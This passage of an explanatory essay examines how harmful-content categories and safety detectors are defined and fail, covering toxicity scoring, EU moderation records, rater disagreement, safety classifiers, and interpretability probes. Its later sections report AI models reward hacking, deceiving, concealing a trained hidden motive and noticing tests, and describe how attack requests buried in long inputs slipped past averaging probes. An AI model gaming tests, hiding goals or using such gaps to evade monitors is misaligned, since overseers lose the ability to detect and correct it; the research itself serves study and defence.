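Jigsaw had already found a related fault. Early versions scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. In the training data, "gay" appeared in about 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, so the model learned to associate the word with toxicity. Jigsaw's researchers added harmless text containing such words and, with unusual openness for a company, published the problem and ran a public competition to find better solutions. Adding harmless text works best for words that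 somebody has thought to check. Bias against a dialect is harder to correct this way because dialects also differ in grammar and in what familiar words mean.

Jigsaw also retrained the model repeatedly without giving users version numbers or a record of changes. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49%, and the new scores changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. A developer could therefore have appeared to make a model safer by testing it later, although some updating was necessary because slurs and coded language change.

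Using Perspective both to filter training data and to test the resulting model made Perspective's mistakes harder to notice. If the filter wrongly removed conversations in African American English, the model would have less chance to learn the dialect. The model would then score better on Perspective's test for avoiding that dialect.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be worse. In tests on real posts, Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but did better than academic models.

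Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective, its text-scoring service, will close after 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool has fallen. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February and will not help users move to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but after the closure nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective to check an old finding. They warn that OpenAI's free moderation service could create a similar dependence, since it has a fixed list of 13 categories and the model behind its name can change.

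### What the European database records

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain each decision to restrict a user's content and to send a record of the decision to a public database, which opened in September 2023. Each record must include a category from a fixed list.

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million moderation decisions from ten days in November 2023. Platforms based 99.8% of them on their own terms of service and 0.2% on the law. Facebook justified every terms-of-service decision as a violation of "sections 3.2" of its terms. TikTok used the same sentence to describe the facts behind 98.5% of its decisions.

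The 99.8% is the share of decisions that cite a platform's own terms. Some later work treats it as the share put in a catch-all category, but a platform can cite its own terms and still choose a specific category such as fraud. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci's study is better evidence on catch-alls. It covered all 353 million decisions that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. On five of the platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, the most common category was "scope of platform service", which combined matters as different as nudity, age limits, language requirements and banned goods.

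Platforms could add keywords to make a category more precise, but four of the eight added none. YouTube put a keyword on about 83% of its records, and the keyword was always "other". The company explained that it had not finished matching its own categories to the EU's. Some of the vagueness came from the list itself, because a platform could file a sexual image under either pornography or "scope of platform service". Two companies might therefore record the same decision differently without either making a mistake.

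The rules in the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* took effect on 1 July 2025. They introduced standard templates for the reports that platforms publish and brought the database's categories into line with those templates. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says that people can now easily compare platforms on subjects such as scams or the protection of minors.

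The categories are now the same in both places, but not necessarily clearer. The list in the European Commission's *API and Schema* no longer includes "scope of platform service" or pornography, and instead has "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) note in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the keywords under this heading include nudity, adult sexual material, age restrictions and banned goods. Keywords are still optional, so a platform can remove a nude photograph and record only an "other violation". Every banned post violates the platform's terms, so "scams" and "other violation" may both accurately describe the same post.

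Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort 447 policy documents from 31 services into the EU's categories. The "other violation" category received 21.4% of the labels, often alongside a specific category. This is weak evidence, because a human annotator who checked 75 passages agreed with only about 12% of the model's uses of that category. The overlap in the official list is stronger evidence.

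In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined 630 million decisions from the first six months under the new rules and found that all eight platforms still had faults in their reporting. The figures were fairly close for violations of Facebook's terms that the company found itself, with 184 million actions in the database and 172 million in the company's report. For users' content on YouTube, the database had 170,000 actions and the company's report had 30 million. The researchers could not tell which figure was closer to the truth, but a gap that large makes it risky to compare YouTube with other platforms.

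### Algospeak

The database covers only what platforms restrict. It has no record of what people reworded beforehand because they expected a restriction.

*Algospeak* is a common name for words that people substitute for ones they think software will penalise. *Stronger Together* (2025), a paper on hate speech research, cites "unalive" for killing or suicide and "seggs" for sex. It treats these words as part of ordinary language change, formed in the same ways as other new words.

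Much of the research on algospeak, the substitute wording people use to avoid moderation, concerns people who believe they have broken no rule. In 2023 Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug published interviews with 19 TikTok creators, who largely used algospeak to avoid restrictions they considered unjustified. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes a study of which kinds of substitute wording users had seen and which they had used. Its examples include alternatives to "gay" and "LGBT", which are ordinary words for people to use about themselves. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes algospeak as a response to excessive moderation and notes that restrictions can cost creators income.

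These studies show more about what users experience and believe than about how the filters work. A creator whose video gets few views can't easily tell whether software restricted it or people found it dull. But a mistaken belief changes someone's wording as much as a correct one does. If a company keeps its rules vague, people may avoid words it never meant to discourage.

This makes updating a filter difficult. Someone who writes "unalive" may be encouraging suicide, mourning a friend or advertising a helpline. If the company adds the word to its filter, the filter will again catch the mourner, who may switch to another word. If it doesn't, its count of posts about suicide will gradually become less accurate. Substitute words can also become ordinary slang. A classifier that treats them as signs of evasion will then be wrong about most of the people who use them.

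### Do fixed categories make decisions consistent?

Platforms reply that having no fixed categories would be worse. Monika Bickert, then Facebook's head of global policy management, conceded in 2017 that its policies did not always lead to perfect outcomes, but said it needed standards it could apply consistently worldwide. The old instruction to remove anything uncomfortable supports her argument, since reviewers in Texas and Jakarta would have removed very different things. A written rule also gives users something definite to criticise, as the "black children" slide did once it became public.

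The same rule can still lead to different decisions. Later in 2017 ProPublica asked Facebook about 49 items that users thought its reviewers had handled wrongly. Facebook admitted mistakes in 22 cases and defended its decision in 19. In the remaining eight, it either said that reviewers had never properly judged the item or lacked the information to answer. Because users sent in only decisions they disagreed with, 22 out of 49 is not Facebook's general error rate. But the mistakes happened despite a detailed rulebook and weekly audits. Executives also made exceptions. Zuckerberg let Trump's 2015 call for a ban on Muslims entering the United States stay up, although it appeared to break the rule against calls for exclusion.

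Moderation software applies one threshold to every post but doesn't work equally well on all of them. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci's study includes Facebook's own figures for its automated moderation in late 2025, which were 100% for accuracy, 96% for precision (the share of flagged posts that break a rule) and 52% for recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags).

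These figures are compatible when violations are rare. Suppose that 100 posts in a million break a rule, and the system flags 52 of them along with two harmless ones. It makes 50 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.995%, which rounds to 100%. But 48 of the 100 offending posts stay up, and the people who wrote them are treated very differently from those who wrote the other 52.

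Fixed categories therefore do more to standardize instructions than outcomes. They can also repeat a mistake on a huge scale. The legal scholar Kate Klonick told ProPublica that Facebook had probably deleted the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam thousands of times under its nudity rule. Facebook reversed its decision in 2016, after Norway's leading newspaper published a front-page letter to Zuckerberg. Klonick worried that celebrities and world leaders had far more power than ordinary users to get the rules changed.

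### How the Oversight Board can change a definition

Meta's Oversight Board gives ordinary users a way to challenge a rule. Meta set up the Board to review difficult moderation decisions and funds it through a trust. The Board began accepting cases in October 2020. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but may reject.

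Some of those recommendations have changed what a category means. In one of the Board's first cases, Facebook had removed a post for quoting the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. The policy banned "praise" and "support" of dangerous people without explaining either word. The Board restored the post and asked for definitions, which Facebook published later in 2021.

Meta made a larger change to its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". It had removed posts that used the word for anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, which led to more removals than any other single word or phrase. In March 2024 the Board advised Meta to end the blanket ban because the word has several meanings and people also use it for victims of crimes and accidents. In July Meta agreed to remove such posts only if they also contained signs of violence or broke another rule.

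The Board can examine only a tiny fraction of disputes. By the end of 2021 users had sent it more than a million appeals, and it had published 20 decisions. It also usually acts after Meta has put a rule into effect. In April 2025 the Board criticised Meta for announcing its January policy changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. It recommended that Meta remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy and assess the changes' effects on human rights, but it had no power to restore the old definition.

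## What controlled tests on models and raters show

When Meta narrowed its rule on the word "shaheed", outsiders had no good way to measure the effect, because users' posts kept changing too. In a controlled test, researchers keep the texts the same and change one thing, such as the rater, the classifier or the training examples. These tests are often artificial, but they can show whether people agree on what a label means and whether a detector responds to what its label names.

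### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 messages as harmful, and only five of the flagged messages are the same. The reviewers still agree on 90 messages, because neither flagged 85 of the others. Most of that agreement would have happened by chance. If each had flagged 10 messages at random, they would have agreed on about 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

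κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Correcting for chance agreement can make high agreement look much weaker. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) compared two classifiers for detecting "controversial" questions. They gave the same answer on 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was only 0.094. One flagged 87 questions and the other 1,052, so the label covered very different sets of questions. In *MUSE* (2026), two automated judges of harmful responses agreed on 98.3% of cases with a kappa of 0.65, which most researchers would call substantial agreement, though it is less impressive than 98.3% suggests.

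Kappa also varies with the material. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), the average kappa among the same three judges was 0.84 in one test scenario and 0.44 in another. So even if a developer reports one agreement figure for a whole vocabulary, the judges may hardly agree on one of its terms.

### What raters mean by "unsafe"

A low kappa shows that raters disagree, but not why. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to find the reasons by using each rater's labels to work out the rules that rater seemed to follow.

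The researchers first built a vocabulary for expressing the rules, much as Guide Labs built Atlas. GPT-4o listed the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a widely used collection of labelled conversations. Software removed near-duplicates and grouped the rest into 483 clusters, which GPT-4o named as concepts. For example, "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". The concepts record what a text mentions and leave open whether the mention is harmful, because the researchers wanted to study that judgement.

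For each rater, an algorithm then looked for rules of the form

unsafe if (concept A and concept B) or (concept C and concept D) or …

The team first tested the method on five language models acting as raters. Any two models disagreed on 10–20% of the BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons. The learned rules correctly predicted 71–83% of a model's labels on new examples. That is good for such simple rules, but they caught only 47–78% of the responses the model had called unsafe, so they missed a fair amount of what the model was reacting to. As a check, the team told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered the difference.

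The human ratings came from a different dataset, in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. The team made a new list of concepts for it, because the original 483 did not describe a chatbot's conduct, such as asking a follow-up question. It then compared each person's rules with rules learned from experts' labels, and found three common reasons for calling a response unsafe when the experts had called it safe:

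- Some people rated the whole conversation, including the user's offensive messages, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's response.
- Some thought that changing the subject was not enough and that the chatbot should have refused or corrected the user.
- Some objected to friendly follow-up questions that encouraged the user to continue with a harmful subject.

Only the first is clearly a mistake, and better instructions might fix it. The other two concern cases that the definition of "safe" did not settle. If someone added that changing the subject is acceptable, agreement would probably rise, but only because the writer had chosen one side.

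Safety ratings also differed by age group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. If a developer settles such cases by majority vote, the model's training data will omit the objections of a sizeable group.

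The rules are easier to trust for finding disputed cases than for explaining what raters were thinking. One rule specific to college-educated raters combined false claims, coordinated misinformation and a refusal by the chatbot, but its example was a chatbot recommending tea for a cough, which seems to have little to do with refusal or coordinated misinformation. The method also lets a concept make a text count only as less safe, never as safer. The researchers suggest adding minority groups' rules to the majority's, which would protect more people from content they find harmful but also block more content.

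### How much does a rater's background matter?

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for safety datasets that included both the raters' demographics and where the raters came from. Only 8 of 1,062 candidates qualified. In one of the eight, 97% of the raters came from a single cultural zone, a group of countries whose people answer the World Values Survey similarly.

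The researchers fitted a statistical model with separate terms for the individual rater and the item, then checked whether adding the rater's background improved its predictions. Adding cultural zone improved them in six of the eight datasets, even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. They estimate that around 10% of the items were culturally sensitive, meaning that raters chosen without regard to culture would probably have labelled them safe, but people with a particular set of cultural values considered them unsafe.

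On average, though, cultural zone accounted for only about 5% of the variation between raters, and demographics for about the same. Most of the variation was between individuals with similar backgrounds. A developer would therefore need many raters from each region to represent its views.

Group averages can still change which items get a label. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated the common practice of collecting a few ratings per item by repeatedly drawing five ratings of an AI-generated image and its prompt from one ethnic group and five from everyone else. Pools of South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 items for bias that the other raters marked as safe, out of about 1,000 items of all kinds.

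Women and men can differ in how harmful they rate content even when it isn't about gender. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men did, and the difference was nearly the same after the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related items. A company that consulted women only about its "sexism" category would miss most of that difference.

### Safety classifiers with different taxonomies

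Automated raters disagree too, partly because their makers gave them different vocabularies. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) ran the classifiers from four safety benchmarks on the same model outputs. One was Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, Perspective, and the others were built to detect implicit hate speech, compliance with harmful requests, and failure to refuse. For most pairs, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was below 0.20.

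That is very low, but the classifiers were not all built to measure the same thing. Polite instructions for making a weapon comply with a harmful request without being toxic, so accurate classifiers for toxicity and for harmful compliance should score them differently. The result is a problem mainly for anyone who reads all four scores as measures of "safety". The test also used five old models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

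Classifiers with more similar purposes agree more closely. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, two general safety classifiers, and 0.56 across four evaluation methods. Each method was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm, but the overall trends were mostly the same. The choice of classifier may therefore matter little to a developer checking whether a new model is safer than the last one, but it would affect a user whose message one classifier blocks and another allows.

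*Bielik Guard* (2026) tested several classifiers on Polish text in a way that separated errors from disagreements about definitions. People checked the texts each classifier flagged against that classifier's own definition of unsafe content. Only 8% of the texts flagged by the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 were judged unsafe under its own definition. The test did not measure how many unsafe texts each classifier missed, so a classifier that flagged very few texts could have scored well.

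A safety classifier that accepts a developer's own written policy can still apply a mismatched taxonomy, because new instructions may only partly replace the vocabulary it learned in training. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that Llama Guard often failed to flag insults as "rude" even when given the social network Bluesky's policy, which defines the term. Llama 4, a general model from the same company, followed the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar weakness in image classifiers, which could often spot risky content but did not consistently change their verdicts when the policy changed. Anyone who writes a custom policy should test it on cases where it differs from the classifier's usual categories.

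The classifier described in Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a third label, "Controversial", for inputs that reasonable policies might treat differently. Operators can use this label to find the cases that need a decision, although the Qwen team's examples still determine what counts as controversial.

### Probes that met longer inputs

A developer can settle on a definition and still build a detector that doesn't match it. Google DeepMind's probes for cyber-attack requests worked fairly well on the short inputs they were trained on. Kramár and colleagues then hid attack requests in whole code repositories, with inputs of up to about a million tokens. The simplest probe, which averages its score over every token, missed 99% of these requests.

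A dangerous request hardly affects the average score when it is surrounded by enough harmless text. Suppose each token of an attack scores 10 and each harmless token scores −1. A 100-token message that is half attack averages 4.5, well above zero. If the same 50 attack tokens are added to 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the request is just as dangerous, but the average is −0.999, almost exactly what harmless code would score.

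The team tried several other ways of combining the scores:

| How the probe combines scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest single-token scores (one version) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
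| Weighted average, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Using the highest single-token score caught every long attack but also flagged most harmless inputs, because almost any million tokens of code contains something that looks suspicious. Using the highest average over ten tokens was a good compromise. Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. The team chose the ten-token method for its further experiments, and the findings informed the probes Google deployed.

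These methods all used the same definition of a cyber-attack, and all but the last used the same short training inputs. Yet some detected nearly all the long attacks, while one detected almost none.

The chosen probe also responded partly to the subject of a request. It flagged 6.7% of short, harmless questions about computer security, such as how attackers exploited a known flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach, but 0.7% of harmless coding requests. This difference was partly deliberate, because the team had counted false alarms on unrelated traffic 25 times as heavily as those on security questions.

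### Deception probes

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained deception probes on instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-playing scenarios, then tested them in more realistic settings. Later researchers have tried to find out when such probes fail.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested deception probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. On text like their training examples, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.998, so a deceptive example almost always scored higher than an honest one. Their performance collapsed when the researchers changed the style of the text in eight ways. The probes had apparently learned something about the style of the deceptive examples as well as what made them deceptive.

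Probes trained on examples in more varied styles had an average AUC of about 0.98, even on styles they had not seen. The paper therefore attributes the earlier failures to narrow training examples rather than to probes as such. However, a single direction reached an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80, and probes trained on one subject area often failed on another. This fits with the results of Natarajan and colleagues, who looked for one probe that would work for every kind of deception. Their best general probe improved AUC by 0.032 over the baseline, while picking the best probe for each kind in hindsight improved it by 0.108.

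Role-play can make a lie-detection probe perform worse than chance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports that an earlier probe had an AUC of 0.982 on answers Gemma 3 wrote itself while playing a character, but only 0.201 when the researchers supplied the character's answers. Chance is 0.5, so the probe usually scored true answers as more dishonest than lies. The paper's own probe, trained on more varied examples, stayed at 0.900 or above in every such test on three models.

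Other results are more encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on models telling politically motivated falsehoods, and all four types of probe had an AUC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. It also tested one type on eight models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. That probe's median AUC was 0.908, but a score based on the models' own reports of whether they had been truthful did about as well, at 0.913. This comparison may overstate how reliable self-reports are, because a more deceptive model could lie in its report too.

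A probe with a high AUC can still miss many cases at the thresholds a developer would want to use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of an agent's harmless turns, it caught 57% of the cases. At 1%, it caught only 19%. Even a 1% false alarm rate adds up when an agent works for a long time. If errors were independent, a harmless session of 50 turns would have about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^50). Most developers would probably want a stricter threshold, and the probe would then catch even fewer cases.

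### What counted as reward hacking

A model is reward hacking when it finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining models' internals, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that three of the most capable open models did this in 50–96% of attempts across three common tests for AI agents.

Those figures depend on a broad definition of cheating. Goodfire's description includes stealing an answer key, exploiting bugs and manipulating graders, which nearly everyone would call cheating. But the company says it mostly saw models recognising that they were in an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, or copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem themselves. A programmer who guesses what the tests will check may still write a good program. Under a definition limited to tampering with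 tests or stealing answers, the rates would presumably be much lower.

Goodfire built a detector using the same kind of subtraction as persona vectors, applied to simple, made-up coding examples. Goodfire then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that most activated the resulting direction. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests and not in normal use. Another was about an AI that hid information in an image so it could cheat at a later task. Neither resembles the training examples, which is good evidence that the direction represents something like gaming a measure and not just a quirk of the code. Goodfire also reports that its probes caught cases that another model missed when it read the agent's written reasoning.

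A probe that generalises well can raise false alarms if its concept is defined broadly. For example, a probe that responds to thoughts about gaming a measure may also respond when an agent notices a loophole and decides not to use it. Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause training runs or to find badly designed tasks. A false alarm matters little if it only leads someone to inspect a task. Training a model against the probe would be riskier because it could weaken the probe, an example of Goodhart's law.

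### A concept found by comparing models

All of these detectors were built for a concept someone had already named, but in 2025 OpenAI's researchers found an important concept without choosing one beforehand. They were studying why training GPT-4o to give bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. A model trained this way might suggest selling counterfeit goods when asked how to make money quickly.

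Someone who wrote a list of concepts to watch during such training would probably have started with bad car advice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, instead compared the model's internal features before and after training, in four steps:

1. They ran both versions on 44 test questions, and a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features recorded which features were active.
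2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of those features, and kept the ten that did most to make it misbehave without making it incoherent.
4. They named the ten by reading the texts that activated each one most, with help from another OpenAI model.

The most powerful feature, which the researchers called "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm, including "sarcasm in fiction", which a safety team would probably not have listed as a danger in advance.

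The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already noticeably more active, although the model still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Misalignment appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same test.

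The search still depended on how the researchers defined misalignment. Their definition covered malicious intent toward humans and support for illegal or unethical acts, but explicitly excluded a desire for more power. The ten features are the ones that best controlled the behaviour they tested for, so a different definition could have produced a different ten. The researchers also showed that they could rank the features using the training data alone. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but a person would have had to recognise them there. The researchers don't know how well they could have identified the features that matter without a test for the bad behaviour.

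Naming a feature is also a judgement. Steering with the "toxic persona" feature made the model recommend illegal acts but did not make its factual answers less accurate, while steering with the "sarcasm/satire" feature did reduce their accuracy. A developer who relied on the more alarming name could miss a model that had started giving wrong answers.

### Free text instead of a list

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do without a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation h into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone:

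h → text → h'

Training reduces the average squared distance between h and h', so the text has to carry information about the activation. The finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts suggested that, well before it wrote any Russian, the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A list of concepts might have included "Russian", but probably not "the user is secretly a Russian speaker".

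The team also ran a controlled audit on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score AI responses, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered the motive behind the odd behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the new tool succeeded 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

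That is a large relative improvement, but the agents with the tool still failed at least 85% of the time. The tool mainly helped them connect odd behaviours to the motive, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. When agents could search the early training data, where documents described the supposed flaws, ordinary search worked well and the new tool added nothing.

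The explanations also contain invented details. One explanation of an activation from a poem included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text the model had read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. Anyone can catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but a claim that the model suspects a trick can't be checked that way.

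The researchers made choices here as well. To get the system started, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries naming the four or five features of a text that matter most for predicting what comes next, and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They also had to choose which layer to train the system on, and in the audit, a system trained on a later layer did not mention the hidden motive.

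Researchers also need named concepts to count how often something appears in free-text descriptions. Anthropic reports signs that Claude knew it was being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and under 1% of ordinary conversations. To get these figures, the team had to define "evaluation awareness" and have a model apply the definition to the descriptions. It sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any token met the definition, so a larger sample would probably have given higher percentages. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of employees' coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only for comparisons.

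The compute required will also limit the method's use. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Developers can use it to investigate a suspicious case and then build a probe that needs little compute for whatever they find, but that adds another concept to a fixed list.

### Do two autoencoders find the same features?

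Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. If sparse autoencoders revealed a model's own concepts, the runs should have found the same ones.

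Earlier work by Leask and colleagues found that the features an autoencoder learns also depend on how many it is allowed to have. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes on a model that processes chemical structures. In the first layer, more than 80% of the smaller autoencoder's features had a very close match in one twice as large, but in other layers only 55–65% did. A chemistry model may not be typical, but choosing an autoencoder's size is much like Guide Labs' choice of 80,000 clusters, because a broad "deception" feature in a small autoencoder might become several narrower ones in a large one.

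*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, changing only the random start. On average, a feature from one run had a match in about 75% of the others. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. These unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, and removing them worsened the model's predictions only slightly.

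The two studies used different models, sizes and ways of matching features, so 30% and 75% are not directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, taken together, covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, but the autoencoders divided it up differently.

This suggests that developers could take a fairly easy precaution by training several autoencoders and building the watch list from features that keep recurring. Gerasimov and colleagues built new autoencoders from such features and lost almost no accuracy. But unstable features were also rarer, active on about 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The researchers also judged a feature's importance by its effect on ordinary text. A feature that mattered only in rare, dangerous situations could look unimportant by that measure, and a developer who kept only the recurring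 features might discard it.

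## What happened when users and the public were asked to choose

So far, the people who decide what to detect have almost always worked for the developer or on a research team. There have been a few attempts to let others choose. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked roughly 1,000 members of the public how their models should behave, and some newer tools let a system's operators or users write its categories. The results are fairly encouraging about people's ability to write sensible rules, but less encouraging about how many of those rules companies adopt.

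### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that looks for ways to give the public a say over technology, asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The constitution consists of principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", that guide the model's training and so shape its answers. Anthropic's weapons filter uses a different kind of constitution.

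The participants roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not select for race. The team also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Staff still made many of the choices. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. They also removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a new principle could not give the model any means of reporting. As a result, participants could choose how the chatbot should talk about a crime, but not what should happen after it noticed one.

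To pick the winners, software sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A has 80% of the participants and group B has the rest. A statement that 95% of group A and 30% of group B support has 82% support overall, but its consensus score is only 0.285 (0.95 × 0.30). It would fail, because the effective cut-off was 0.723. This stops a majority from imposing its rules on a minority. But it also stops a minority from adding a protection that the majority doesn't care about, since a protection that 95% of group B and 30% of group A supported would get the same score.

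Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team took the highest-scoring public statements until it had 95 as well. About half the concepts in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions:

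| Measure | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

Elo points come from head-to-head comparisons by human raters, and a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of them (1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 0.53). The raters therefore found Anthropic's version only slightly more harmless. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's version was less biased in all nine areas, including age, race and disability.

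The lower bias is evidence for the principles more than for voting, because Anthropic's staff could have written the same principles. But they had not, which is a reasonable argument for asking the public.

The public's model matched American opinion slightly less well than Anthropic's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give political opinions. People may hold strong views and still not want a chatbot to repeat them, so a company can't learn which rules the public wants by polling people about politics.

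### What Anthropic kept

Anthropic added one principle from the exercise to the constitution for its next models. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the principle tells Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and adding it reduced stereotype bias. If about half of the public's 95 ideas were new, Anthropic left out several dozen new ideas.

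In January 2026 Anthropic published a far longer constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks external reviewers. The law professor Gilad Abiri objects that the document never mentions the 2023 experiment and "incorporates none of its lessons". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) argues that a company can be open about its rules without having any democratic authority to make them.

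The claim that Anthropic used none of the lessons is hard to prove. Its new constitution includes a principle about drawing on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal rigour, which is close to the impartiality the public asked for, though Anthropic could have arrived at this principle in other ways. Abiri's argument about authority would hold even if the new constitution had kept every public idea, because nobody who took part in 2023 had any right to object when the company rewrote the document. Abiri also notes that models built for the US military may not follow this constitution, so public input to it might not affect every version of Claude.

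### OpenAI's survey

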